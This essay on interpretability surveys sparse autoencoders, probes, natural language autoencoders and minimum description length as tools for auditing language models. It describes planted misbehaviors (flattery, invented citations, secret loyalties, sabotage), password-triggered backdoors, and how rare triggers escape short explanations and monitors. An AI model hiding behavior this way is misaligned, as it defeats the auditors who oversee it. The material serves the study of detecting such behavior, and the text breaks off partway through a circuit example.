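# Are shorter explanations of neural networks more trustworthy for oversight?

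## Four ways to judge an explanation of a network's internals

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. One network can have many explanations of very different lengths, such as a sentence of English, a list of sixty concepts, a small program, or a proof with thousands of steps. An auditor, whose job is to find out whether an AI model misbehaves, may therefore have to decide whether to trust a shorter explanation over a longer one. Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler of two equally good theories, suggests trusting the shorter one. The rule holds for neural networks only if short explanations also tend to be accurate, readable by a person, and useful for catching misbehavior.

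### Activations and audits

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, each activation has 768 entries. Whatever the model has worked out about the text can affect the next word only through these numbers, but they mean little to a person. The usual hypothesis about why, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) summarizes it, is that a network represents more concepts than an activation has entries, so the concepts overlap and each entry takes part in many of them.

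An audit looks for behavior that the developer did not intend and that ordinary use may not reveal. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created practice targets for auditors by training models to flatter users, invent citations, oppose AI regulation or hold secret geopolitical loyalties. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rehearsed its own pre-release audit on models it had trained to delete data, break code or answer questions unhelpfully.

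An auditor's black-box tools work only through text, so they depend on the behavior showing up there. The auditor can chat with the model, write the first words of its answer and let it continue, or have it write the user's next message. White-box tools read the model's activations, or change them to see what happens to the output. Reading activations is most clearly useful when an auditor wants to know whether a model took a conversation for a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that a model asked about this afterwards may draw conclusions from the whole conversation that it had not drawn at the time, and that its answer is useful only if it is honest. Activations are produced during the conversation itself, but each consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the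 auditor needs a stand-in that is shorter or easier to read. Any such stand-in counts as an explanation, whether it is a list of concepts, a text, a simplified program or a proof.

### Three tools that read activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in one activation and gives out a list of features, with a strength for each. The features are entries in a large dictionary that the SAE has learned from many activations of the same layer, and ideally each stands for one concept. To rebuild the activation, the SAE multiplies each active feature's stored direction by its strength and adds up the results:

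$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the stored direction of feature $i$, $z_i$ its strength, $b$ a fixed offset and $\hat{x}$ the rebuilt activation. Most strengths are zero. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) gives the example of an SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 features in its dictionary and 65 active at a time. The average number of active features, written L0, measures the SAE's sparsity, and a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Training rewards the SAE only for rebuilding activations from few features, so the features have no names at first. A person or a language model names each feature later by looking at the texts where it is strongest and describing what they have in common. The auditor mostly works with these labels. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent consult an SAE. The agent received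 the fifteen strongest features at each token it picked, with a short description of each.

A probe uses an activation to predict one property, such as whether the text is in French. A researcher collects activations from texts with and without the property and fits a simple classifier to them, usually a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a cut-off. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) defines a probe as "a freshly fitted linear decoder". The researcher has to choose the property in advance and find labeled examples of it, which is difficult for forms of misconduct that nobody has thought of yet. However, probes and SAEs are both simple linear operations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presume that this makes them less able to add information that the activation does not contain.

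A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary prose. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of a word in its input and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor receives only those passages and turns them back into an activation, which training pushes toward the original. Nobody tells the verbalizer what to write about, so it can mention something the auditor had no reason to ask about. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, gives an example in which a model is partway through a rhyming couplet and the verbalizer's text mentions "rabbit", the word planned for the end of the next line. Producing these open-ended descriptions takes a lot of computation, at roughly 500 tokens of output per activation.

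### The four criteria

Description length is the number of bits needed to send someone an explanation, plus the bits needed to correct its errors. Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine one person sending a network's activations to another. The sender transmits the active features and their strengths for each activation, and sends the decoder that turns features back into activations only once. Instead of counting the bits needed to correct errors, the two people agree on a tolerance beforehand and compare only explanations that stay within it. Bits are a convenient unit because they can measure the length of a feature list, a paragraph or a program. In practice, researchers often count something easier, such as L0 for an SAE, tokens for a text, or the computation needed to check a proof. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish the number of entities an explanation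 posits, the bits needed to state it and the shortest program that could generate it. They warn that the same explanations may rank differently under different kinds of simplicity.

Reconstruction fidelity is how closely one can recover the original activation, or the network's output, from the explanation. For activations the usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

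The numerator is the average squared distance between an activation $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat{h}$. The denominator is the error from ignoring the explanation and always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

One can also measure fidelity at the output. Researchers run the model, replace the real activation with the reconstruction and see how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a test suite for SAEs, express this as the share of loss recovered:

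$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's prediction error with the real activation, $H^*$ is its error with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is its error with zeros in place of the activation. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is 2, $H^*$ is 2.8 and $H_0$ is 10, the score is 0.9.

Human interpretability is how well a reader can understand an explanation and use it to predict the network's behavior. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose several tests. In forward simulation, people see an explanation and an input and have to predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and have to name a change to the input that would change the output in a given way. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used forward simulation. Each participant predicted an AI's decisions in 20 trials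 and was scored on the share they got right. The researchers recorded separately how good people thought the explanations were, since feeling that you understand an AI doesn't prove you can predict what it will do.

Human readers are slow and costly, so SAE researchers often use a language model instead. In the version that *SAEBench* adopts, the model writes a description of a feature from texts that activate it, then uses the description to guess which texts in a new set will also activate it. The feature's interpretability score is the accuracy of these guesses. This score measures a language model's understanding, which may not match a person's.

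Detection usefulness is how much a tool raises the chance that an auditor finds real misbehavior. Doshi-Velez and Kim call a test application-grounded if it gives people the real task and checks whether the explanation helps them, for instance, to identify more errors. Nobody has a list of real misbehavior to check the auditor's findings against, so researchers plant some. In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behavior into a model and an auditor, human or AI, tries to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues use an AI agent that can always chat with the model and sometimes has one extra tool. The agent ends each investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behavior, and a language model checks whether any of them is right. The difference the extra tool makes to the success rate measures its usefulness, at least for planted behaviors.

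*Would this change your answer?* studies odd behavior that appears in a model's replies without being planted. Karvonen and colleagues test whether a tool helps an agent predict which edits to the prompt would change that behavior. Using natural behavior is an advantage, but the test measures prediction, and an auditor who predicts well may still not know where to look.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

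An explanation can have a high fidelity score and still contain false statements. Suppose a model is reading a passage about a king of Korea's Joseon dynasty, and the NLA's text describes a formal history of the Joseon court but names the wrong king. "Formal history", "Joseon" and "king" bring the reconstruction near the original activation, and the right name might move it only slightly closer, so the text can earn a good FVE despite the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe errors of this kind, in which the dynasty is right but the king does not appear in the passage. Such a claim is called a confabulation, a term that Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, apply both to claims that the source text contradicts and to claims that it merely fails to support. Dingeto treats whether a word is true and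 whether the reconstruction depends on it as separate questions, since a verbalizer and a reconstructor that train together could come to use a false word as a private signal.

The wrong king is a fairly harmless error, because anyone can check it against the passage. But if the text also said that the model is searching its memory for the king's successor, readers couldn't use the passage to check that. Faithfulness is whether such a claim about the network's computation is true. In Šekrst and Geld's formulation, the role an explanation attributes to a state must be the role that state plays in producing the output. FVE can't show whether this is so, because it compares one list of numbers with another.

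An intervention can test a claim about computation. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a model asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The proposed explanation is that the model first identifies the state as Texas, then uses that to find Austin. When researchers suppressed the internal feature for Texas and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as the explanation predicted. A check like this takes a lot of work for every prompt and covers only the part of the explanation that somebody thought to test.

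Auditors most want faithfulness, but it is not among the four criteria because it cannot be measured directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on differing assumptions. Readability is a risky proxy. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a judge who receives an algorithm's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation. If the explanation does not match how the algorithm reached its prediction, the judge may be worse off for being convinced by it.

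### Why the criteria might agree

One can reasonably argue that all four criteria should favor the same explanations. Suppose a network adds two whole numbers between 0 and 99. If it has memorized the answers, an accurate description is a table with 10,000 entries. If it has learned to add, a few lines about digits and carrying are enough. Those lines are short and reproduce every output, and a person who reads them can predict the answer to a sum the network has never been given. They should also help an auditor. If somebody had tampered with the network so that it gave a wrong total whenever the first number was 37, an accurate description would need an extra line that would be easy to notice.

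Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that good explanations in general compress observations by exploiting regularities in them. As networks learn to generalize, they also develop internal structures that compress information about the world, so a good explanation of a network should uncover that compression. On this view, simplicity is evidence that an explanation is true, as well as a convenience for the reader.

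I think the weak point of the argument shows up in the same example.

Without the line about 37, the description is shorter and easier to read, and it still gives the right answer for 99 sums in 100. Its fidelity barely drops, but the auditor has lost the only line that mattered. Dangerous behavior in a language model may be much rarer than one case in 100, and an explanation that misses it loses very little on a score averaged over ordinary text.

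Evidence on how often the criteria disagree in practice comes from several kinds of work. The mathematics of description length shows what a preference for short explanations rewards. In networks small enough to take apart, researchers can check an explanation against a known mechanism. They usually cannot do this in large language models, so they compare SAEs and NLAs on various scores, or give explanations to people and other language models and count correct predictions. Some audits use models with planted misbehavior, so the answer is known but the problem is artificial. Developers' published reports on their pre-release audits deal with the real problem, but nobody knows beforehand what there is to find.

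## What description length rewards and what it leaves out

Counting bits is one way to decide whether a description of the adding network should include the line about 37. The method comes from the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) summarizes the principle as the view that the shortest description of some data is also the best explanation of it.

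### Paying for the explanation and its errors

In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald motivates the principle with three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line program can print it. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern, but that imbalance is enough to compress it to roughly 7,200 bits. The more regular a string is, the shorter its description can be, so Grünwald treats learning from data as finding ways to compress it.

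The simplest version of MDL uses a two-part code. A sender transmits a hypothesis $H$ and then uses it to transmit the data $D$. The best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total:

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

$L(H)$ is the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis. $L(D \mid H)$ is the number of bits it takes to state the data to someone who already knows the hypothesis. If the hypothesis assigns the data a probability, $L(D \mid H)$ is $-\log_2 P(D \mid H)$, so likely data take fewer bits to state than surprising data.

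Grünwald's standard example is fitting a curve to scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to state but leaves large errors to correct. A curve that passes through every point leaves no errors, but its many coefficients take a lot of bits. The total number of bits for the curve and its errors is usually smallest for a fairly simple curve that misses most points by a little. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) say in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that any bits added to the hypothesis must reduce the bits needed for the data by a larger amount.

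Suppose the adding network's answer is one too high whenever the first number is 37, which affects 100 of the 10,000 possible sums. A description that says only "it adds" needs a list of those 100 exceptions, and picking out 100 cases from 10,000 takes about 800 bits. The line `if a == 37: total += 1` has 22 characters, or 176 bits at eight bits per character. By the same measure as before, adding this line therefore shortens the combined length of the description and its exceptions, even though leaving it out would reduce the description's accuracy by only one percentage point. Description length does better here than an average fidelity score because it includes the bits needed to list the errors.

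Short explanations are not necessarily more likely to be true. Grünwald explicitly rejects that reading of MDL and defends the principle as a strategy for learning from limited data. A very flexible hypothesis can fit the accidents of a small sample and then predict badly, while a simple one gives a better idea of how well it will predict. As data accumulate, MDL allows more complicated hypotheses. An auditor can run a network on as many ordinary inputs as the budget allows, so scarce data are a weaker reason for brevity in auditing than in most sciences, though inputs that trigger misbehavior may still be very scarce.

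Yang and colleagues give some evidence that compression and good prediction are correlated in neural networks. They imagine sending the labels of a set of images in blocks, with each block encoded by a network trained on the earlier blocks. They count the extra bits this takes compared with using the fully trained network from the start. On two standard collections of small photographs, the number of extra bits had a correlation above 0.9 with the generalization error, which is roughly how much worse the network does on new images than on its training images. However, the result is about how compactly a network has learned its task, and a compact network could still have a misleading explanation. The result also covers only average performance on new images of the same kind as the training images.

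### Counting the bits in a sparse autoencoder

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply MDL to SAEs by treating the list of active features as a message. They give an approximate upper bound on its length for one token:

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

$L_0$ is the average number of active features, $B$ is the number of bits used for each feature's strength, and $D$ is the number of features in the dictionary. The sender needs $\log_2 D$ bits to identify each active feature, or about 14.6 bits for a dictionary of 25,000. Activating fewer features shortens the message. But reaching the same accuracy with fewer active features usually requires a larger dictionary, so each one takes more bits to identify.

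The bound has no term for errors, because every SAE in the comparison must stay within an agreed tolerance, $\varepsilon$. The tolerance can apply to the reconstruction error or to the increase in the language model's prediction error. Ayonrinde and colleagues train several SAEs that meet the tolerance and round the strengths as coarsely as it allows. They then calculate each SAE's average message length from how often each feature takes each value, and pick the SAE with the shortest.

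For GPT-2, the paper compares a published SAE with two extremes: sending the raw activation, and using a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible input, so that exactly one entry is active at a time. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the inputs are 128 tokens long, so this dictionary would have $50{,}257^{128}$ entries, and naming one of them takes about 1,999 bits.

| What the sender transmits | Calculation | Bits per token |
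|---|---|---|
| 65 active features out of 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| The raw activation of 768 numbers | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One entry out of $50{,}257^{128}$ | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for the one-entry code, which is 7 multiplied by 1,999. Their formula adds the two numbers, which gives about 2,006 bits. After the correction, the SAE still has the shortest message, but the one-entry code is now shorter than the raw activation.

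None of these figures includes the bits needed to send the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave them out because the sender transmits the dictionary only once, so its share of the total becomes negligible over a large dataset. This is reasonable for the SAE. At seven bits per number, its dictionary takes about 134 million bits, and the SAE saves 3,971 bits per token compared with raw activations, so the savings exceed the dictionary's size after about 34,000 tokens. But the one-entry code's dictionary grows with the data, so it shouldn't be left out. Each new input needs a new entry of 768 numbers, which takes as many bits as the raw activation, and the sender still has to identify the entry. With the dictionary included, the one-entry code is the longest of the three.

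The comparison also favors the SAE because, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, the SAE recovers 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes lose nothing. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller count for the vision model DINOv3. It adds up the bits needed to encode which features are active, their strengths, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary. It also counts fewer bits for naming the active features, because the order in which the sender lists them doesn't matter. In the GPT-2 example, naming the set of 65 features this way would take $\log_2 \binom{25{,}000}{65}$, or about 648 bits, instead of the 950 in the simpler bound, which would bring the total down from 1,405 to about 1,100.

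To choose their tolerance for error, Fel and colleagues degraded DINOv3's activations step by step and measured how well simple classifiers could still use them. Classifying images and marking out objects worked almost as well with only about 80% of the variance remaining, but estimating depth needed about 90% to keep 95% of its accuracy. A tolerance that is harmless for one purpose can therefore damage another, and neither figure establishes how much error is safe for finding misbehavior.

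A short message may also be unreadable. A compressed computer file is short, but no part of it means anything by itself. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement that they call independent additivity:

$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

Here $e(z)$ is the explanation of all the active features together and $e(z_i)$ is the explanation of one of them. Under this condition, a reader can understand each feature separately and then combine the results, just as "big", "blue" and "ball" combine into "big blue ball". Without it, the reader would have to learn how features change one another's meaning, and 25,000 features form more than 312 million pairs. An ordinary SAE meets the condition as far as its arithmetic goes, because it adds up the stored directions. Readability is therefore an extra condition on the code here, because counting bits would not impose it.

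Brevity and readability coincided in a small experiment that met this condition. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and held the reconstruction error constant. SAEs with many active features learned small fragments and dots. SAEs with very few active features and large dictionaries learned something close to whole digits, copied from the training images. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits. This is encouraging, but the researchers relied on their own judgment that strokes are the more meaningful parts, and nobody tested whether the strokes helped a reader predict anything.

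### When fewer active features cost more bits

The whole-digit features show that an SAE can be too sparse. Similarly, in language models, larger dictionaries tend to break one feature into several narrower ones (feature splitting). This is useful if the narrower features mark a real distinction, but Ayonrinde and colleagues mention an SAE that learned dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts, which seems wasteful.

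They analyze the simplest case, in which properties A and B are each present or absent. An SAE can store one feature for A and one for B, and activate both when both properties are present. Or it can store three features that never occur together: A alone, B alone, and A with B. Both dictionaries reproduce the activations equally well. Splitting the features into these three cases always lowers $L_0$, because an input with both properties activates one feature instead of two.

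The effect on description length depends on how often A and B occur together. A yes-or-no feature with probability $p$ costs on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per input. Suppose A and B each occur on one input in ten.

| How often A and B occur together | $L_0$, two features | $L_0$, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
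| 8% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

When the properties coincide on 1% of inputs, they are unrelated, and splitting the features makes the message longer. At 8% they nearly always occur together, and splitting makes the message much shorter. Splitting starts to shorten the message at about 2.5%. Someone minimizing $L_0$ would split the features at both 1% and 8%, but someone minimizing description length would split them only when the properties are sufficiently correlated.

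This result depends on sending each feature separately. The two dictionaries distinguish the same four situations, so a sender who used the relations between features would need the same number of bits with either dictionary, 0.938 when A and B are unrelated and about 0.680 when they coincide on 8% of inputs. Independent additivity justifies counting each feature's bits separately, so the bits here partly measure how well a dictionary suits a reader who takes features one at a time.

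Sparsity and description length can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose half of all texts are about animals, and half of those are about birds. A sender could first say whether a text is about an animal and then, only if it is, whether the animal is a bird. This nested message takes 1.5 bits on average, while a message using separate features for "bird" and "other animal" takes 1.62 bits. But the nested version has a higher $L_0$, 0.75 compared with 0.5, because a text about birds activates both nested features. Ayonrinde and colleagues conclude that minimizing $L_0$ never leads to such a hierarchy, although the hierarchy is shorter and arguably closer to how people think about animals.

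Fel and colleagues found a comparable case in a real network. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has a group of neurons that detect curves at different orientations. An SAE uses a separate feature for each narrow range of angles. Fel and colleagues instead grouped directions into blocks, so that the sender names a block and then gives a position inside it. A single block covered every orientation. Naming blocks also takes fewer bits. Choosing any 16 directions out of 32,768 takes about 196 bits, while choosing 4 blocks of 4 directions out of 8,192 blocks takes about 47. On DINOv3, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. An SAE's many curve features therefore partly reflect the kind of explanation an SAE can give, and the shortest SAE explanation may still be much longer than the shortest explanation of any kind.

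The features that lengthen a description may be the ones that interest an auditor. Suppose a model inserts a security flaw only when its input both mentions a customer's name and requests code. If the two coincide no more often than chance, storing their combination as a feature makes the description of the activations longer, so the shortest dictionary leaves it out. The auditor then sees two features that look harmless and has to guess that their combination matters.

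### Three meanings of "simple"

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three kinds of simplicity: parsimony (the number of entities), conciseness (the number of bits), and complexity (the length of the shortest program). Counting active features corresponds to parsimony, and counting bits to conciseness.

Parsimony is the easiest to explain but depends on what counts as an entity. Feature splitting reduces the number of entries active at once but increases the number in the dictionary, so it makes an SAE more parsimonious by the first count and less by the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a very complicated object and a very simple one each count as one entity. Grünwald gives the example of two formulas for how bright a light seems to people. Both have two adjustable numbers, so they look equally simple by that count. When researchers generated small samples from one formula and fitted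 both to them, the wrong formula fitted better in 67% of trials because it could match more patterns.

Counting bits accounts for differences in size, but the same hypothesis can be short in one code and long in another. An abbreviation agreed on in advance makes a long explanation look short, and so does a feature label such as "deception" if nobody counts the text that defines it. The bit count also depends on the precision of the numbers, as Yang and colleagues note for network weights. Grünwald describes a more refined version of MDL that removes much of this freedom to choose a code by measuring how many distinguishable patterns a whole family of hypotheses can fit. It applies to well-behaved statistical models, which don't include English sentences about a neural network.

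The length of the shortest program is less arbitrary. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest programs for the same data differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the data are. The measure also captures patterns that simple frequency counts miss. The digits of π look random, but a short program can produce any number of them. But no program can find the shortest program for every set of data, so an auditor can never be sure they have found the shortest account. For short data, the difference between languages may also be large enough to change which account is shortest.

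This matters when someone has deliberately hidden a behavior. Suppose a short scrambling formula determines which inputs make a model misbehave. Someone who doesn't know the formula sees only failures that seem unrelated, and has to list them one by one. The explanation that includes the formula may be the shortest, but no search is guaranteed to find it.

### Rare behavior is cheap to omit

In the example of the number 37, the shortest description included the fault because the fault was common. Suppose instead that a language model has a hidden rule that produces a harmful reply to one input in 100,000, and that stating the rule takes 500 bits. For simplicity, assume every reply is either normal or harmful. A million inputs will then produce about ten harmful replies. Identifying them takes about 180 bits, or 18 bits each, which is less than the 500 needed to state the rule. The shortest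 description is therefore that the model behaves normally, with ten listed exceptions. Stating the rule gives a shorter description only after about 28 exceptions, or about 2.8 million inputs.

The ten exceptions are still in the message at this point. An auditor who read the corrections as well as the explanation would find ten strange replies and might work out the rule from them. A sensible precaution is therefore to keep and review whatever an explanation fails to account for.

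A tolerance for error removes even that trace. If the description may be wrong on one input in a thousand, the sender can leave out both the rule and the list. More data don't help, because the error rate stays within the tolerance. Published SAEs allow much larger errors, though their errors are distances between activations, not counts of wrong replies. The 7% of variance that the GPT-2 SAE fails to recover could easily include something that occurs once in 100,000 inputs.

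The problem is worse if the trigger never appears in the sample. For example, a developer could have trained the model to respond to a password that no ordinary user would type. The description then fits the sample perfectly with or without the rule, so including the rule adds 500 bits and saves none. A trigger can also be missing by chance. If it occurs in one input in 100,000, about 37% of samples of 100,000 inputs will not contain it.

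Description length also doesn't account for how harmful an error is. Under the code in this example, an exception takes 18 bits to encode whether the model has misspelled a name or leaked a customer's bank details. An auditor would accept a much longer explanation to learn about the leak, but $L(H) + L(D \mid H)$ doesn't include that preference.

Averaging causes a related problem for explanations of single decisions. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) studies short explanations that imitate a model near one input. Such an explanation can be accurate on average over that neighborhood but wrong in the part where the reader applies it. The paper also found that, in practice, when an explanation was short enough to use and properly anchored in that part, a small average error reliably indicated accuracy there. This helps somewhat if an auditor already has a suspicious input to examine,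 but it doesn't help the auditor find one.

SAEs do miss rare concepts in practice. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that an SAE trained on bird photographs had no feature for purple underparts, which very few birds in the collection have. None of the four images retrieved for the concept showed it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) describes earlier work on a large language model, where an SAE had features for some San Francisco neighborhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops. That work suggested that an SAE might need a billion features to reliably capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

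Part of the trouble comes from how SAEs learn. Training adjusts each feature according to an average over many inputs, so a feature that is active on few of them receives only a small adjustment. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) rescales the adjustments to compensate, and proves that rare and common features then learn at the same local rate. On artificial data with known features, the method detected rare ones with few misses and few false alarms. However, rescaling can't help an SAE learn a feature that doesn't occur in its training data.

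### Giving dangerous inputs more weight

An auditor doesn't have to use ordinary text. If dangerous situations matter more, the auditor can include more of them in the sample. Suppose the auditor collects inputs so that the hidden rule fires on one in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000. Stating the rule then shortens the total description after about 44,000 inputs instead of 2.8 million. Description length is calculated the same way, but it now measures how well an explanation covers the cases the auditor cares about.

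Muhamed and colleagues do something like this for SAEs. They start with a small set of example texts, search a large corpus for similar ones, and continue training a general SAE on the results. For physics, they expanded 9,200 tokens of examples into 13.9 million tokens of training text. The specialized SAE's features covered a larger share of the rare words in physics papers than the features of an SAE trained further on general text. In another test, they guided the search with only five short biographies and used the resulting SAEs to remove gender information from a classifier that guesses people's professions. This raised the classifier's accuracy on the group it classified least accurately by 12.5%.

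They also change how training combines the errors on different inputs. Instead of the average, they use a tilted loss:

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

$L_i$ is the error on input $i$, $N$ is the number of inputs and $t$ sets the amount of tilt. When $t$ is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the average error. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest single error. If one input in 100,000 has an error of 1 and the rest have none, the average is 0.00001, but the tilted loss at $t = 20$ is about 0.42, so reducing that one error lowers the loss substantially. Muhamed and colleagues report that the resulting features have wider coverage but give less precise control over individual concepts.

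Both methods depend on assumptions about the behavior. Searching for similar texts may take only five examples, but they must be relevant to the behavior. An auditor worried about fraud can collect texts about fraud, but these won't reveal that the model misbehaves when a harmless-looking recipe contains a particular word. To choose recipes instead, the auditor would already have to know about that problem. The tilted loss needs no examples, but the triggering input must be in the data and must produce a large error. A small change in an activation could alter the model's behavior without producing a large error.

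Auditors can still give more weight to broad categories of input, such as those that involve money, weapons or the model's own training. This makes sense if misbehavior is more likely there. But the description length then depends on the auditor's judgment about where the danger lies, so two auditors with different worries would get different shortest explanations of the same network.

### Many short explanations of one network

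Even if the auditor has chosen the right inputs and tolerance, there may be more than one shortest explanation. For example, XOR is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute it by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking whether the first is 1 without the second or the second is 1 without the first. Both explanations use three logic gates and always give the right output, but they describe different intermediate steps.

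In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that compute XOR correctly by themselves. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations, each assigning a logic gate to every neuron. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where the algorithms' steps might occur. They tested each match by changing an intermediate value in the network and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Across the two algorithms, 159 matches passed perfectly.

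When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. But no network had only one circuit reading. Méloux and colleagues concluded that choosing the sparsest explanation would not single one out. They also doubt that one extra node justifies rejecting an entirely different account.

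Researchers have run into this without looking for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two groups who analyzed the same mathematical task and explained the same model in ways that both appear valid but describe contradictory mechanisms. SAEs have a milder version of the problem. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should check whether SAEs learn the same features each time, finds that allowing too many active features can produce near-duplicates and make the result depend more on the random starting point. Allowing too few forces the SAE to merge or ignore some of the true features. How reproducibly an SAE learns a feature also depends on how often the feature occurs.

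An explanation can also look short because its complexity is elsewhere, such as in the map that connects it to the network. To test by intervention whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers need a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, any network can match any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions, including that the network solves the task and that every layer preserves all the information about the input.

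They tested how far this goes in practice with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to pick the one that appears only once. With a complicated map, it perfectly matched untrained language models. It also matched small models that never learned the task. The explanation is only a sentence long, but in these cases the map must be performing the computation that the explanation attributes to the model.

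The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, and finding one from limited data can be harder. In another experiment by Sutter and colleagues, one of three candidate algorithms never scored much above 50% with any map they tried. Simple maps were also more discriminating. In the name task, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training. Adding the map's bits to the algorithm's would penalize complicated maps, which seems a fair way to apply MDL. But the number of bits again depends on the code, and a network might really store information in a complicated way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. They note that probing researchers have tried description length, among other remedies, without settling how complex a probe should be.

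Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic view that having several explanations need not matter if each one helps people predict or control the network's behavior. This works well for XOR, which has only four possible inputs, so every perfect circuit predicts the network's output on all of them. A language model has far more possible inputs than anyone can run, so two equally short explanations may agree on every input in an auditor's sample but disagree on one that a user types later.

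## Short explanations tested on small circuits and models

Researchers can check whether a short explanation of a small enough circuit or network is correct by trying every input and following every step. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, has used such cases to develop its own way of scoring explanations.

### Counting surprise in a Boolean circuit

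ARC calls its method surprise accounting. It adds up the coincidences that an explanation relies on and the surprise that remains for someone who knows the explanation:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

Surprise is measured in bits. One head from a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit, and ten heads in a row have 10 bits.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from 2024, applies the method to a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit takes eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Its top half combines them in pairs, using four gates, then two, then one. The bottom half does the same with the same eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines the two results. NOT gates on some wires flip the value. The output is TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs, although the arrangement of gates looks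 random.

Without any explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits.

A simple explanation points to the final gate. An OR gate gives TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so it makes TRUE more likely than an AND gate would. Noticing that the gate is an OR costs 1 bit, and the total falls to

$$1 + 256\log_2\frac{1}{0.75} \approx 107.25$$

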